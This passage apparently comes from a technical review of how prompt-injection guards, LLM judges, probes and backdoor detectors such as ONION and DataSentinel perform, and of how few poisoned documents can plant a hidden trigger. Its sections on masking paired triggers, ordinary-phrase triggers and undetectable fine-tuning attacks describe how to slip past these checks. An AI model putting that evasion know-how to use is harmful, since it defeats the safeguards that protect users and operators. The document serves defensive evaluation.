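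Prompt Guard's 15.7% is far below the 97.5% that Meta reported for Prompt Guard 2 at a stricter false positive rate. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as an attack. The Singapore attacks used devices such as invented emergencies and fictional framing, and many may never have explicitly told the model to override its instructions. Prompt Guard 2's results also vary widely between public test sets. *Prompt Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, lists a 97% detection rate on prompts from a game in which players try to extract a secret password, but an F1 of only 0.24 on a general collection of injections.

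The comparison somewhat favors the judges. Le and colleagues picked harmless messages that included work instructions resembling attacks, and their judge's prompt has a rule for that kind of message, while the encoders had no such help. The same choice of messages probably makes every false positive rate higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. The figures for Amazon's commercial guard imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless messages but only 59 of the 159 attacks, which looks like a mistake in the setup.

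The GPT-5.1 judge had a precision of 98% in this test, where attacks made up 17% of the messages. At the earlier worked example's base rate of one attack in 10,000 inputs, its precision would be about 2%.

False positive rates can also miss damage to ordinary work. Hong and colleagues measured how well protected models still did on harmless tasks. PrimeGuard, which has a language model assess a request's intent and risk before deciding how to handle it, cut average attack success on five open models from 37.9% to 6.9%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4 percentage points, but scores on two tests of following detailed instructions fell by 10 and 12 points. A crude keyword filter cut attack success to 7.4%, but lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 55 points. Because the filter disrupted so much else, its low attack success rate is little evidence that it can recognize attacks.

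### The same sentence from different sources

Suppose an office assistant that can read email and edit a calendar encounters the sentence "Please move Thursday's meeting to 3 pm and tell everyone." What it should do depends on information that isn't in the sentence.

| Who wrote it | What the user asked for | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a message to the assistant | The change itself | Move the meeting |
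| A colleague, in an email | A summary of new email | Mention the request and change nothing |
| A colleague, in an email | Help with scheduling requests from the team | Move the meeting |
| A stranger, in an email | Help with scheduling requests from the team | Leave the meeting alone |

A guard that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in all four cases. If the score is above the threshold, the guard blocks two legitimate changes and an honest email. If it is below, the stranger's request also gets through. Adding the sender's identity isn't enough, because in the second case the colleague's email is harmless, but the user hasn't asked the assistant to act on it.

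Meta tried to build part of this distinction into the labels of its first Prompt Guard model. According to the model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, a request to recommend one product over all others counted as an "injection", a label meant for filtering third-party content. A user could make the same request without triggering the "jailbreak" label. Developers had to decide which label mattered for each source. But third-party text is full of things that resemble instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) counted either label as an alarm and found that Prompt Guard 1 flagged between 60% and 100% of the clean texts in seven ordinary tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection.

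Meta dropped the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 because it had proved too broad to be useful. The narrower definition avoids many false alarms, but it also excludes the stranger's email, which politely asks for a change and doesn't try to override anything. The judge from Le and colleagues has a similar gap. Under its rules, work instructions are legitimate however forcefully worded. That makes sense for messages from users, but for incoming email it would let the stranger's request through.

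An LLM judge can take the source and the user's task into account if the developer includes them in its prompt. An encoder can't do the same unless it was trained to, but the developer can set a stricter threshold for text from outside sources. Both approaches require the application to track where each piece of text came from. The judge must also infer how much the user meant to delegate, which a broad request such as "deal with my inbox" leaves unclear.

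### Planting a test task

DataSentinel works on a different principle. Instead of comparing a text with known attacks, it checks whether the text changes what a model does. It builds on an older method called known-answer detection:

1. Generate a random secret key, such as seven letters.
2. Tell a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows.
3. Add the email or web page that needs checking.
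4. Flag the text if the key is missing from the model's output.

If the model doesn't repeat the key, this suggests that something in the text diverted it from its task. The attacker may know the method but not the key, and so can't simply write the expected answer into the text. When an ordinary model served as the detector, however, the method flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of one kind of optimized injection. If the detector's model resists an injection, it repeats the key as instructed, and the detector passes a text that might still hijack the application.

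Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack. If ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the key, training minimizes

β · (average ℓ on clean texts) − (average ℓ on injected texts),

where β sets the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. The model learns to repeat the key after clean text and to lose it after an injection. Training alternates between this step and a simulated attacker, who looks for injections that still control the application but leave the key intact. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor.

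Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on nine published kinds of injection. It missed at most 7% of injections in any combination of attack and task, and usually missed none. It flagged one of 700 clean texts, but that sample is too small to establish the very low false positive rate a detector needs when attacks are rare. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the application's model to do its task. A smaller detection model with a billion parameters took 0.7 seconds and was almost as accurate. A conventional classifier built on the same base model flagged between 10% and 98% of clean texts, depending on the task. It was trained on a single type of task and apparently learned features of that task as well as of injections.

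The method can miss attacks that leave the application doing its usual job but make it get the answer wrong. For example, a carefully worded review that contains no instruction can mislead a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Such a review need not distract the detection model from its key. DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks when the application's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis and the attacker had optimized the text against the detector. This is the problem of adversarial examples, which Tramèr studied in images.

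A planted task also can't determine who may give instructions, because the detection model gets no information about the sender or the user's request. The colleague's email and the stranger's would still produce the same result. The clean texts in the test included spam text messages, which often urge the reader to do something, and DataSentinel flagged none of them. But the test included no honest emails with requests an assistant could carry out, and a model trained to be easily distracted might fail to return its key on those too.

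## Detectors on data from unfamiliar sources

Guards and probes usually perform best on prompts similar to their training data. Once deployed, they also receive text from sources their developers never collected, such as a new customer's email archive. Several studies measure how much performance drops when the source changes. The attackers in these tests do not adapt to the detector, so the failures come only from ordinary changes in the data.

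### Learning the source instead of the attack

Researchers often build training sets by combining public collections, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 harmless business emails with 10,000 role-play jailbreaks. A classifier could label every text correctly by checking for a subject line. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the texts for testing, the classifier will get those right too, with an AUC of 1. But it would label any injection that arrives by email as harmless.

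Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. A random train-test split can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works equally well on both parts. A better test is to train on all collections but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each collection.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran this leave-one-dataset-out test on 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and harmless text. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out. Only six of those contain both attacks and harmless prompts. The detectors were probes on the hidden states of four models.

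Fomin reports that the probe's AUC was 8 to 16.5 points lower across four models when the test dataset was new to it than when the pooled data was split at random. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two smaller Qwen models.

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin computed the AUC. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell on all six datasets that came with their own test sets.

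| Dataset | Accuracy when the probe trained on the same source | Accuracy when the source was new |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless business email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
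| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A probe trained without Enron messages flagged about 17% of them, which would make it useless for screening a company's mail. Datasets of a single kind make shortcuts easy, but they only partly explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets.

Performance on a new source was also hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of one and 43% of the other. When Fomin held out both together from training, average accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had helped the probes detect requests from the other. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of one set of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

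### Why the shortcuts are hard to remove

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, to measure how much information about the source the hidden states contain. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each represents one concept. Accuracy was 89.1% with raw hidden states.

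Fomin then looked for individual features that worked as shortcuts. If feature j has weight wⱼ in the full attack classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give between 7 and 28 features on Llama.

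Deleting those 14 features barely changed the results, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 cause the gap. Fomin also tried erasing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset, which was more informative. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while erasing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some datasets changed far more, with accuracy rising 21 points on one set of injections and falling 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to help identify attacks too, so erasing it also weakens detection.

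This was one of seven standard fixes that Fomin tried. Three ways of giving some datasets or attack types more weight in training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing attacks with harmless prompts made no difference. Training the detector against an opponent trained to predict the dataset raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but unevenly. Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma raised accuracy the most, by 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, but none came near closing the gap.

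A different training objective may help more. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trace shortcuts to the way most guards train, which rewards a correct verdict and nothing else. In one of their examples, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdicts of existing guards, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse them. Their own guard estimates how probable the whole text x is under each label and computes

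s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

The guard uses the likelihood-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with estimates in place of the true distributions. Every word contributes to the score, so a single phrase should have less influence. The guard had the best average rank on seven benchmarks it was not trained on, and it wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts that contained alarming words. It still learns both distributions from labeled collections, so it could learn the quirks of those collections.

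### Released guards on the same prompts

Fomin also ran released guards on the 105,000 prompts. The table lists each guard's detection rate beside the Llama probe's, with the probe's threshold set to match the guard's false positive rate. The judge is Llama 3.1 8B with a short prompt.

| Attacks caught | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Llama judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
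| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections in an agent's tool outputs | not tested | 24.3% | not tested | 87.9% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

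Each guard did well on the attacks closest to its purpose. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, caught nearly all the harmful requests but only about a quarter of the indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections while flagging 0.4% of harmless prompts. The probe caught fewer at the same false positive rate. Fomin writes in the summary that the probe leads on indirect attacks, but it does so only at looser thresholds, which would produce seven to eleven times as many false alarms.

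The comparison isn't entirely even. The probe was never trained on the dataset it was tested on, but Prompt Guard 2's training data may include some of these public collections. Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction is also suspicious, because all of those prompts contain the same developer instructions to guard a secret however the user asks for it. Prompt Guard 2 received those instructions along with each attempt and may have flagged the instructions rather than the attempt.

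The judge's results depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. Fomin tried four versions on a smaller set of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Judge's prompt | Indirect injections caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

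The security analyst version flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one collection. Much of its high detection rate therefore came from flagging nearly everything in that format. A fifth version asked the model to reason first, and on every attack the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict. These figures are from a small model released in 2024. Larger judges are probably less sensitive to the prompt, but a detection rate for "an LLM judge" is still hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

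### The best detector changes with the data

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* examines whether any one kind of detector remains the best as the data changes. The paper trains a range of detectors on 694 prompts, most of them attacks. The simplest uses a weighted count of words and word pairs, while others use sentence embeddings or one of two encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some versions add hand-written rules for signs such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or fake system messages. The paper then tests the detectors on prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar sets.

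They ranked the detectors by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless text) and by detection rate at low false positive rates.

| Test data | Highest macro-F1 | Attacks it caught at 1% false positives | Most attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa, with or without rules (0.95) | 55–56% | DeBERTa (74%) |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa (0.75) | 34% | RoBERTa with rules (46%) |
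| New injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | Word counts (0.81) | 23% | DeBERTa (35%) |
| Qualifire's jailbreaks and harmless prompts | Embeddings with rules (0.73) | 6% | RoBERTa with rules (12%) |

Each of four detectors had the highest macro-F1 on a different dataset, but none also caught the most attacks at the strict setting on the dataset where it led. Word counting did best on the third dataset because the attacks there used explicit, distinctive vocabulary. Adding hand-written flags for attack phrases to the word counts lowered macro-F1 from 0.81 to 0.62 and the detection rate at 1% false positives from 23% to 1%, because the harmless prompts contained many of the same phrases.

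LLM Guard, a released toolkit that uses Protect AI's classifier, varied just as much. On the third set, it caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of attacks at a 5% rate. On Qualifire's prompts, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, more than any detector trained for the study.

Some of these rankings are unreliable. The third set has 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows only three false alarms, and DeBERTa's 35% varied by about 19 points depending on its training prompts. The detection rates are also optimistic, because they assume a threshold chosen separately for each test set using the correct labels, which an operator wouldn't have for new data.

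In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold for each of three released guards to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection of direct injections, then tested the guards on other data without changing the thresholds.

| | Protect AI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed (original collection) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
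| Scams and misinformation planted in documents, missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the task, missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

The false positive rate rose from 1% to between 2.7% and 39.7% on documents. All three guards did well on jailbreaks but badly on planted instructions that change the task, such as requests to answer in another language. Such instructions contain nothing harmful, and many would fall outside Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack.

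Biswas stresses that the guards classified the attacks they missed as harmless with high confidence, scoring them below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These low scores largely follow from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, because any missed attack had to score below the threshold.

Sometimes a detector's only problem was its threshold. A small Qwen model used as a judge ranked the task-changing injections well, with an AUC of 0.909, but missed 80.5% of them at its fixed threshold. Recalibrating the threshold on a sample of the new traffic could catch many of the missed injections. It would not help Protect AI's guard, whose AUC on the same attacks was 0.424, slightly worse than chance.

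### Harmless text that contains attack words

Guards that have learned to associate words like "ignore" and "override" with attacks block harmless questions, such as whether someone can ignore a compiler warning or how to override a default setting. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure this problem. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts, and kept 113 words that both a language model and human reviewers associated with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless prompts containing these words. The set has 339 prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three of the words.

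Li and Liu compared the share of these prompts that each guard flagged with the share of attacks it caught in two other collections.

| Guard | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

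Prompt Guard 1 flagged nearly every harmless prompt too, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged harmless prompts for containing words common in attacks, but it also missed most of the attacks. Newer guards do better on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such words. At Biswas's fixed thresholds, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13% of these prompts.

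PIGuard is Li and Liu's own guard, a small encoder that they first called InjecGuard and renamed for the published version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*. They reduced its false alarms as follows:

1. Train a guard on ordinary attack and harmless examples.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that it flags reveals a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences that combine the flagged tokens.
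4. Add those sentences to the training data and train a new guard from scratch.

The first version of the guard flagged 25% of NotInject. Adding attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets improved detection but raised that figure to 36%. Retraining from scratch with the new sentences lowered it to 13%. Continuing to train the existing guard on them lowered it only to 32%, evidently because the initial bias was hard to unlearn.

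NotInject partly resembles PIGuard's training data, however. The same language model wrote the extra training sentences and the test prompts, using nearly the same method and the same numbers of suspicious words, so PIGuard may have partly learned what such sentences look like. It flagged more than twice as large a share of the harmless tool outputs that Liu tested as it did of the NotInject prompts.

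Shire and Kim tested this kind of remedy. They assembled 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks and another 872 on security-related topics from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test data flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the purpose-written prompts but left most of the false alarms on the public prompts. Adding more look-alikes did not fix this. Training on examples from the public sources might, but Shire and Kim did not try it.

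Adjusting the threshold wasn't enough either. No detector they trained could keep its F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts; the lowest rates were between 23% and 28%. The best threshold also ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across five training runs of the same encoder on the same data. The public prompts are deliberately difficult, so a general chatbot would have fewer false alarms, but a help desk for programmers or security staff might not.

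A change of subject could also affect only one kind of error. One of Shire and Kim's encoders caught nearly all attacks in other subjects but only 43.5% of those in prompts about code. On legal text, their word-counting detector caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25% of the harmless prompts. An operator who monitored only the number of alarms would notice the false alarms on legal text but not the missed attacks on code.

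## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who poisons training data can make almost any text a trigger, because they change the model itself, while jailbreaks and injections have to work on the model as it is. Defenders have two chances to catch the poisoning attack, with different evidence each time.

### Before training and during use

A defender can screen training examples before using them. A poisoned example usually pairs a trigger with the behavior the attacker wants, such as a harmful answer, so a screening tool can examine both. The attacker also needs many such examples, so the tool may detect the repetition even when no single example looks unusual.

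Once the model is in use, a detector receives one prompt at a time, which may contain the trigger but doesn't show the behavior it causes or the poisoned training examples. If the defender knew that the trigger was a particular phrase, a text search would find it. Otherwise, the defender doesn't know what kind of feature to look for. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers from earlier research, including fixed words, punctuation, sentence structures, writing styles and mentions of future events. Apart from the rarest words, all of these are common in ordinary text.

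A defender could instead try possible triggers on the model, but the number of candidates grows quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion two-word combinations. The defender must also recognize the planted behavior when it appears, which is easy if the model outputs gibberish but hard if it writes a slightly biased summary.

### How ONION finds an odd word

The best-known detector for this second stage looks for words that don't fit. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, started from the observation that almost all attacks on text classifiers at the time inserted a word or sentence unrelated to its surroundings. Their method works as follows:

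1. Use GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the whole text, p₀.
2. Remove one word, measure the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ, and put the word back. Repeat for every word.
3. Give each word the score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is the drop in perplexity that its removal causes.
4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then pass the remaining text to the model.

A defender who has some ordinary text can use it to tune the threshold. At the default of 0, the defense deletes any word whose removal makes the text more predictable.

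Suppose the trigger is the invented word "quembly" in the sentence "The hotel was clean and the quembly staff were helpful." Let each word be one token, with a probability of 0.0001 for "quembly" and 0.25 for each of the other nine. The sentence has a perplexity of 8.7. Removing "quembly" lowers it to 4.0, so the word scores 4.7. Removing "hotel" raises it to 9.5, because "quembly" then makes up a larger share of the sentence, so "hotel" scores −0.8. At the default threshold, ONION deletes only "quembly" and the backdoor stays inactive.

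In a review of 200 words, the same trigger would score only 0.16, because the other words dilute its effect. This may explain why ONION failed on long film reviews in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023). Long texts also take longer to check, because ONION runs GPT-2 again for every word.

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three collections of short texts and two kinds of classifier. ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on ordinary text by about 1 point. In one set of film-review sentences with rare-word triggers, it removed the trigger from 76% of them. The attack then worked on 18% of those, compared with 100% of the sentences where the trigger remained. ONION was much less effective when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, probably because each word in a normal sentence is predictable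 from the others.

ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of ordinary sentences in that set. In one of them, the word "soccer" scored 86.90, while a nonsense trigger in another sentence scored 86.88. A missing word rarely changes whether a review sounds positive, so these deletions do little harm to a classifier, but they matter more if the operator treats each one as an alarm.

### Why two adjacent triggers can hide each other

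ONION scores each word with all the others in place, so two odd words can hide each other. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that ONION dealt well with one rare word but failed on most sentences with two side by side. It usually removed only one, and the other was enough to activate the backdoor.

Adding a second invented word directly after "quembly" shows how this can happen. The result depends on the probability GPT-2 assigns to the second word when it follows the first. The table assumes that each word would have a probability of 0.0001 on its own.

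| Probability of the second odd word, given the first | Perplexity with both | Perplexity after removing one | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.85 | 8.75 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10.92 | 8.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 16.59 | 8.75 | 7.8 |

In the first row, removing either word barely makes the text less surprising, because the remaining word is as surprising as the pair was. Both words would go undetected at any threshold above 0.1, although "quembly" scored 4.7 on its own. In the last row, the second word is just as surprising as the first, so neither masks the other. Language models often assign gibberish a higher probability when it follows other gibberish, so real pairs may fall between these two cases.

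Removing neighboring words together would expose the pair. In the first row, this lowers the perplexity from 8.85 to 4.0, which gives a score of about 4.9. Removing pairs as well as single words would roughly double the number of checks, and an attacker could respond by using three words. Qi and colleagues tried two more elaborate searches for sets of words to delete, but these took longer and worked no better than the simple method.

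### Triggers that read as ordinary text

Some triggers contain no odd word to remove. A grammatical trigger is a particular sentence structure, and a stylistic trigger is a style of writing, such as archaic or poetic language. Deleting a single word usually leaves the structure or style in place. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that changes in perplexity no longer reveal grammatical triggers. Qi and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit, and said that ONION would also have difficulty detecting triggers made by substituting one ordinary word for another.

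Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested a trigger of that last kind, an ordinary surname in a grammatical sentence. They report that ONION found between 0% and 3.9% of the triggers, depending on the dataset and threshold. The exact figures are doubtful because the total number of triggers changes with the threshold, when it should stay the same. But a low detection rate is to be expected, since a surname is normal in that position.

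In *TrapVLA* (August 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested even more ordinary triggers on robots that follow written instructions. They chose harmless opening phrases with low perplexity to trigger planned mistakes, such as letting go of an object too early. They then ran ONION on 148 instructions with a trigger and 37 without, and counted a trigger as detected if ONION deleted any part of it.

| ONION threshold | Triggers detected | Clean instructions altered |
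|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 73.0% |
| 0 (default) | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| −2 | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| −5 | 56.8% | 94.6% |

At the default threshold, ONION altered most of the clean instructions but almost never altered a trigger. At a threshold of −5, it also deleted many words whose removal made the text less predictable, so it was bound to delete some trigger words. Even then, it never removed a whole trigger phrase. It detected two of the four phrases almost every time and never detected one of the other two.

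The test is small, and all its instructions are short commands to a robot. But a language model acting as a judge did no better. Liu and colleagues asked a GPT-5.6 model whether someone had maliciously modified each instruction, and it labeled all 185 as clean. That was reasonable from the text alone, because the phrases are dangerous only when given to the backdoored model, which learned to respond to them in training. Even if defenders found the trigger phrase, searching for its exact wording would not be enough, because the backdoor worked almost as reliably after a word was swapped for a synonym.

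### How few poisoned documents are enough

Defenders who screen the training data don't have to recognize a trigger in use, but the number of poisoned documents can be tiny. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger.

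With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

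Each of those 250 documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A perplexity filter that scores short windows should easily find the random tokens. In the fine-tuning experiment, the poisoned examples contained harmful answers, which a classifier guard might recognize. A third experiment taught a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. The text in both languages was ordinary, so the main sign of poisoning was the sudden switch.

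The experiments therefore show that a few documents can be enough to poison a model, but they do not show that those documents can be hard to find. Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work. They cite a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a planted response without including that response in the training data. Leaving it out would remove the most visible part of the poison.

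Partial detection is less valuable when an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. If n documents must get past a filter with detection rate d, the attacker must plant about n/(1 − d). For n = 250, a filter that catches half the documents raises the number to 500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. One person could still plant 500 web pages. The formula assumes that the filter catches each document independently, but documents made in the same way are likely to pass or fail together.

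A backdoor introduced early in training may also disappear later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors during fine-tuning, found them more persistent in larger models.

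### When every example is harmless

A filter that checks training examples one by one can catch an attack only if some of them look wrong. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) describe attacks in which no example looks wrong. The attacker is a customer of a service that fine-tunes models on examples its customers upload, and wants a model that will help with forbidden tasks.

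They call such an attack pointwise undetectable when every exchange, both in training and in later use, meets two requirements. It must be benign, meaning that the user and the model both follow the provider's rules. It must also be unsuspicious, meaning that the model would have been likely to give that response before fine-tuning. If p₀ is the probability under the original model, x a request and y the response, the second requirement is

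p₀(y | x) ≥ c

for some suitably high cutoff c. This rules out perplexity as a signature by definition, at least for the responses.

Such attacks are possible under two conditions. First, the provider must allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text. Most do, because people have good reasons to ask a model to classify or translate such text. Second, the model must have several natural ways to respond that remain available from one request to the next. The harm then lies in which response goes with which request, and no single exchange reveals this.

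The pattern is invisible in one exchange, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a hotel ends half its letters with "Best wishes" and half with "Kind regards." Someone could arrange for every guest from one city to receive the first and everyone else the second. Each letter would still be ordinary. Anyone who compared closings with cities across 100 letters would notice at once, because such a pattern would arise by chance only about once in 2¹⁰⁰ trials. But they would have to think of making that comparison, and with 1,000 measurable features there are about 500,000 pairs to check. Many of those pairs will be related for innocent reasons, such as formal closings in business mail.

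Davies and colleagues report that their attacks passed both OpenAI's checks and a stricter monitor of their own, which had caught earlier attacks that relied on coded text. Their test used multiple-choice questions with four options, so each answer conveyed only two bits of information. Getting detailed instructions would take far more exchanges and give defenders more data to compare. The result applies to detectors that consider one example at a time. Detectors that compare examples might still work, but Davies and colleagues expect them to be difficult to build because training sets are large and a user's later requests can be mixed with many unrelated ones.

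### A screening test on natural-looking poison

Even poison that doesn't meet this strict definition can be hard to screen out. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes examples to a shared collection to make the resulting model reveal other contributors' questions. The poisoned examples were well-written exchanges about mathematics, with no harmful content. With 50 of them in the training data, one model reproduced 3.7 times as many of the other contributors' questions almost word for word.

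In September 2026, researchers tried to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. They ran each of three text anomaly detectors on the questions alone, the responses alone and both together, with thresholds meant to flag 2% of the examples. They also prompted a language model to judge each example's quality and safety.

| Method | Text examined | Share of poison caught | Share of flagged examples that were poison | F1 |
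|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Questions | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Language model judge | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |
| The other five settings | Various | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data, so flagging examples at random would give a precision of about 2%. Only CVDD improved on that enough to be useful. It learns several typical patterns from the text and flags text that fits them poorly. CVDD may have worked best on responses because some of the poisoned ones posed a question instead of solving one, which is unusual in a collection of worked solutions. If so, what made the examples detectable was the role of the text rather than its wording. The examples were acceptable under the judge's instructions, which covered safety, privacy and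 whether a response suited the request.

CVDD's false alarms would matter little here, since they would remove only about 1% of the ordinary examples. The missed poison is a larger problem because removing 39 of every 100 poisoned examples would leave 61, and 50 were enough for the 3.7-fold increase. The removed examples might have been the most effective ones, but the developer would have to retrain the model on the filtered data to find out.

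### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, training data pass on a trait that has no apparent connection to their content. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. They told one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the trait too, which showed both in its answers about its favorite animal and in a playful, cat-themed writing style.

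A list of numbers contains nothing for a content filter to flag. The teacher model's numbers must differ from those of a model without the trait, because identical data would have the same effect on a student model. But the difference may be spread across so many lists that any one of them contains almost no evidence of it. A defender with many lists from both models could test for the difference statistically, but someone who downloads a finished dataset usually has nothing to compare it with.

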